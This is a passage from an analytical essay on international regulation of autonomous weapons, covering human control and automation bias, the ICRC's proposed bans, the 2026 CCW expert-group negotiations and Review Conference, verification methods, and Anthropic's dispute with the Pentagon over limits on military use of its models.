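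Jamming is a harder problem. Designers can make a weapon hold its fire when it loses contact, but the enemy can then stop it from firing by jamming the link or by destroying the communications towers, as Hamas did at the Gaza border. Limits set beforehand still work without a link, so an army could let a jammed weapon keep attacking vehicles in an area without civilians, but require it to stop if the only targets were people in a town. The army would miss some chances to attack real fighters, and the enemy would have a reason to move into towns.

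### When machines make fewer mistakes

If machines one day distinguish civilians from fighters better than people do, human control might lead to more civilian deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. They say the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry found, more narrowly, that the computer's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. On either account, the people aboard might have lived if the crew had relied on the computer.

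This objection is stronger when people can order strikes than when they can only block them. If firing requires both the software's recommendation and a person's approval, the person can only prevent strikes, so the weapon cannot hit more civilians by mistake than the software would alone, unless the delay lets someone walk into its path. If people can also fire against the software's recommendation, they can add mistakes, as the *Vincennes* crew did. An army worried about human error could therefore let operators block strikes but not order ones the software has rejected.

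A veto can still do harm, because an operator may spare a fighter who later kills civilians, and engineers may accept less accurate software because they expect someone to catch its errors. Researchers therefore have to test whether a veto saves lives overall for each weapon and place, and none of the experiments on automation bias measured this.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would keep human control even if more people died as a result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the Holy See, among others, the view that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies. This objection does not depend on how well the machine distinguishes civilians from combatants, so better accuracy would not answer it.

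## Proposals for international rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Some want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, while others think existing law is enough. They also disagree about whether any new text should be legally binding. Whether the rules would cover police and border guards matters just as much for civilians who live among fighters or march towards a guarded fence.

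### The Red Cross plan

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and on autonomous weapons that target people. Under its proposal, armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They would have to limit the area and duration of each use, keep the weapons away from places with civilians, and have someone supervise them.

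The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains treaty wording for two of these rules. One forbids developing or using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other rule limits targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wants this limit because other objects, such as a bus carrying troops, can return to civilian use before a weapon strikes them.

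Under this plan, autonomous weapons would have very little to attack if the opponent had fighters but no soldiers. They could not target the fighters, or a pickup truck carrying them, since the truck is not military by nature. They could still lawfully target a rocket launcher, and the army could still attack the fighters with troops or remotely piloted drones.

The plan's ban on attacking people and its limit to military objects reinforce each other. Under the ban alone, an army could set a munition to strike a certain kind of motorcycle and kill whoever was riding it. The limit to military objects prevents this. Rifles are a harder case because an army's own rifles are arguably military by nature. Lawyers would have to decide whether a profile of a rifle also "represents" the person holding it.

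In wartime, the plan would ban guns that automatically fire at anyone in an unarmed crowd who crosses a line. It would not ban remotely controlled guns, and it would not have prevented the deaths at the Gaza fence, where soldiers chose whom to shoot.

A CCW protocol would protect crowds less in peacetime. The convention applies only to armed conflict, and even its widest version excludes riots. The ICRC worries that once somebody has developed these weapons, police forces, armed groups and criminals will obtain them. A ban on development would make that less likely, but governments sometimes let police use weapons that they forbid armies to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds.

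### The campaign for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has campaigned for a treaty since 2012, also wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Unlike a CCW protocol, its treaty would cover policing and border control, so it would protect unarmed crowds more than any other proposal. That broader scope makes the treaty hard to achieve in Geneva, because the CCW was not designed to regulate the police.

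The campaign was nevertheless willing to start from the text that the CCW's expert group had been drafting. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on that basis, 66 of them members of the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly describes the group's final report as an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

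### The experts' draft

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group (GGE on LAWS), revised a single draft for more than two years. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional because the members had agreed that nothing was final until they had settled everything.

The provisions on distinction mostly repeated existing law. They banned attacks on civilians and the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. A more practical provision required states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and restrict them to "military objects". The ICRC took this to mean objects that are military by nature, and protested when the July 2026 draft left it out.

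The provisions on control called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even by learning while in use. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable or destroy itself.

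The limit on the number of engagements could do a lot to protect people in a crowd. If a border gun mistook flagpoles for rifles but needed new permission after three engagements, someone would have a chance to notice the error before the gun killed dozens of people. The chair's later text omitted this limit, and Portugal, Ireland and Egypt tried to restore it in September 2026.

The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It required states to keep the weapons under a responsible chain of human command and to have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. It did not require them to compensate anyone or publish the findings, so if an autonomous gun killed a farmer, his family would have no right under the draft to see the results of the investigation. The draft also left the Rome Statute's requirement of intent unchanged, so a commander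 who had only been reckless could still escape conviction at the ICC.

### What the September session removed

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt. The two governments then forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

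A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), lists two more deleted clauses, one requiring the weapons to work predictably and reliably and the other requiring users to consider ethics. Austria's delegate broadly confirmed these accounts a week later without naming any country. According to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

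The clause on human review in the December draft only called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. The Chinese commentary describes the clause as a rule that a person must confirm every target before a strike, but it was probably weaker than that. Such a rule would also have made little sense in a text about weapons that strike without an operator's intervention.

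In January, Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, recorded complaints that wording on predictability was missing. The July draft included it, but it was taken out again at the September session. This removal matters more for distinction than the removal of the reference to ethics, because a commander who cannot predict how a weapon will behave among civilians cannot set sensible limits on its use.

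Under the adopted text, states are still to limit the types of target and the duration and area of the weapon's use, to be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and to guard against automation bias. But the text does not ban attacks on people or restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature. A commander who believed a drone could recognise fighters could therefore still release it over a town, subject to the same law as before.

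### "Control and human judgment"

The September session also replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate explained the change in a debate transcribed in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), arguing that the old phrase suggested a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. People can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan its mission and switch it on.

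Singapore objected to a related proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Its delegate said that nobody could do this in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the new one, though Canada and Panama set conditions.

In the new phrase, "human" describes only the judgement. Greece still understood the text to mean that people exercise the control. Britain welcomed the change because it thought human mechanisms were "only one facet" of the controls that might be necessary. On the British reading, a boundary programmed into a drone could count as control, as long as a person had judged it adequate. The chair's proposal dealt with context in a separate paragraph.

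The change weakens the text less than it may seem. The ICRC itself told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The old phrase was also vague enough to cover limits set entirely beforehand.

Whether states must take the measures listed under control matters more than the phrase itself. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional, while Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Before adoption, Turkey put on record its understanding that the references to control created no new legal standards.

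The delegates also argued about which law should govern the use of the weapons. Panama and Bangladesh wanted to keep a reference to international law in general, because human rights law also applies in wartime. Israel wanted to refer only to international humanitarian law. The chair later summarised the agreed standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under this wording, human rights law could still apply when an occupying army faces demonstrators, but the standard does not cover police who face a crowd in peacetime.

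### Existing law and non-binding rules

Russia told the September meetings that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States proposed a new text that would not be legally binding. In a working paper dated 4 November, it argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These arguments appear in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

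The argument for flexibility is a good one, because the CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003 and a treaty that named particular sensors or programs would soon be out of date. But it is hard to argue that existing law is enough when military manuals interpret it so differently, for instance on how much doubt may remain before an attack. A non-binding text could persuade armies to adopt a common standard, but a government that ignored it would break no new obligation.

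When the opponent has no soldiers, the American and Russian positions would therefore lead armies to change only what they were already willing to change. The case for relying on existing law is stronger for unarmed crowds, because killing marchers who threaten nobody is already illegal in war and peace. A new treaty could still help by banning the weapon before anyone used it, whereas the existing rules on force mostly allow a court to condemn the killing afterwards.

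### The case against a ban on targeting people

A ban on autonomous attacks on people could make some wars worse for civilians. In Wood's example of the city command centre, a treaty banning the drone would still allow the army to drop the deadlier bomb. In a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

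The ban would also protect soldiers inconsistently. Under the ICRC's wording, an autonomous munition could strike a troop carrier with ten soldiers inside but not a lone soldier standing beside it. An army could still shell soldiers in trenches on a front without civilians. A small country facing invasion might reasonably object to giving up a weapon that works under jamming when the invader has not joined the treaty.

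The ICRC's best answer is that autonomous weapons may fail to recognise when soldiers are surrendering or wounded, which is a greater danger for infantry than for tank crews. An army that bought these weapons for trench warfare could also use them when the fighting reached a town.

These objections are strongest when the targets are uniformed troops on a front without civilians. They are weak when the opponent has no regular soldiers and its fighters look like everyone else in a town, because a ban would then mostly prevent attacks that nobody has shown an autonomous weapon can carry out lawfully. States could instead ban autonomous attacks on people only where civilians may be present. That would meet most of the objections, but each army would decide for itself whether civilians were present. Earlier rules on mines also relied on each army's judgment, which helped persuade most states that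 restrictions were not enough.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Nine states, including China, abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so some of the states that voted for it may not want a treaty.

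The opponents cast fewer than 3 percent of the votes in the General Assembly and lost, but the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The majority therefore had to bargain with the United States and Russia when the CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count comes from an organisation that wants a treaty, and the states it lists may not agree on what the instrument should ban. Still, it suggests that a majority of the CCW's members would have started negotiations if a vote had been possible.

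日本時事新聞 compared the main proposals with the decision that the conference adopted:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
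| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal force remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Its supporters then gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

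The final document gives the expert group two years to write an instrument "by consensus". The group will consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states follow it, and whether states need to develop the law further. It must then recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Its next session begins on 1 March 2027. The conference also endorsed the September text but could not agree on its own agenda or rules of procedure.

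This is some progress, because the group previously only had to assemble elements of a possible instrument and must now write the instrument. But Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol again in 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree to a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had called any mandate for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources".

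Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then set their own voting rules and cover the use of autonomous weapons in policing. Major military powers would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did from both of those treaties. The CCW has the same problem, because its protocols bind only the states that join them. The protocol banning blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 members in May 2026. Because the CCW works by consensus, a state can also use its veto to weaken a protocol and then decline to join it.

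### Checking compliance

A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because autonomy depends largely on software. An update could allow a drone that previously waited for an operator's approval to select its own targets. Inspectors would learn little about how an army used its drones by counting them.

Examining the software would help, but states are reluctant to allow it. Under the December draft, each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and states could voluntarily exchange information about how they conducted the reviews. Turkey insisted that the September text not require anyone to share source code or training data.

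Even with access to a weapon's code, inspectors might not be able to tell whether it broke a ban on targeting people. A munition that spares people has to detect them, perhaps with the same program that another munition uses to target them. Inspectors would need to know what the weapon does after detecting someone, and an army could change that between inspections. A rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature might be easier to check after an attack. If the wreckage of an autonomous munition contained a target library that listed pickup trucks, that would be evidence of a violation, because pickup trucks are not military by nature.

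Records could help verify that a person was in control. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep secure records of each attack, including evidence that a human had made the decision. The army could seal the film and data with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that would change if anyone altered the file. If the army gave the code to an international body after each attack, it could keep the film secret, and investigators could later confirm that nobody had altered it.

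This method would expose tampering, but it could not prove that the original record was complete and accurate. An army could leave some strikes unrecorded, or have an operator press a button without looking at the screen. Investigators would also need a reason to ask for a particular file, such as witness reports of a death.

A ban can influence armies even if compliance cannot be fully verified. 虎嗅网 cites an ICRC disarmament adviser's view that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions made even non-members reluctant to break their rules. But five European states left the mine treaty once they feared a Russian invasion. Governments that cannot verify whether others are obeying a ban are more likely to obey it themselves if breaking it would bring little military advantage, and armies expect a large advantage from autonomous weapons.

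### Limits set by a supplier

A company can also try to restrict what an army does with its technology. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September 2026, and The Next Web (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026) reported that the company had sought a rehearing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation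 under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Even if Anthropic wins, its terms will cover only its own models, and an army that objects to those terms can look for another supplier.
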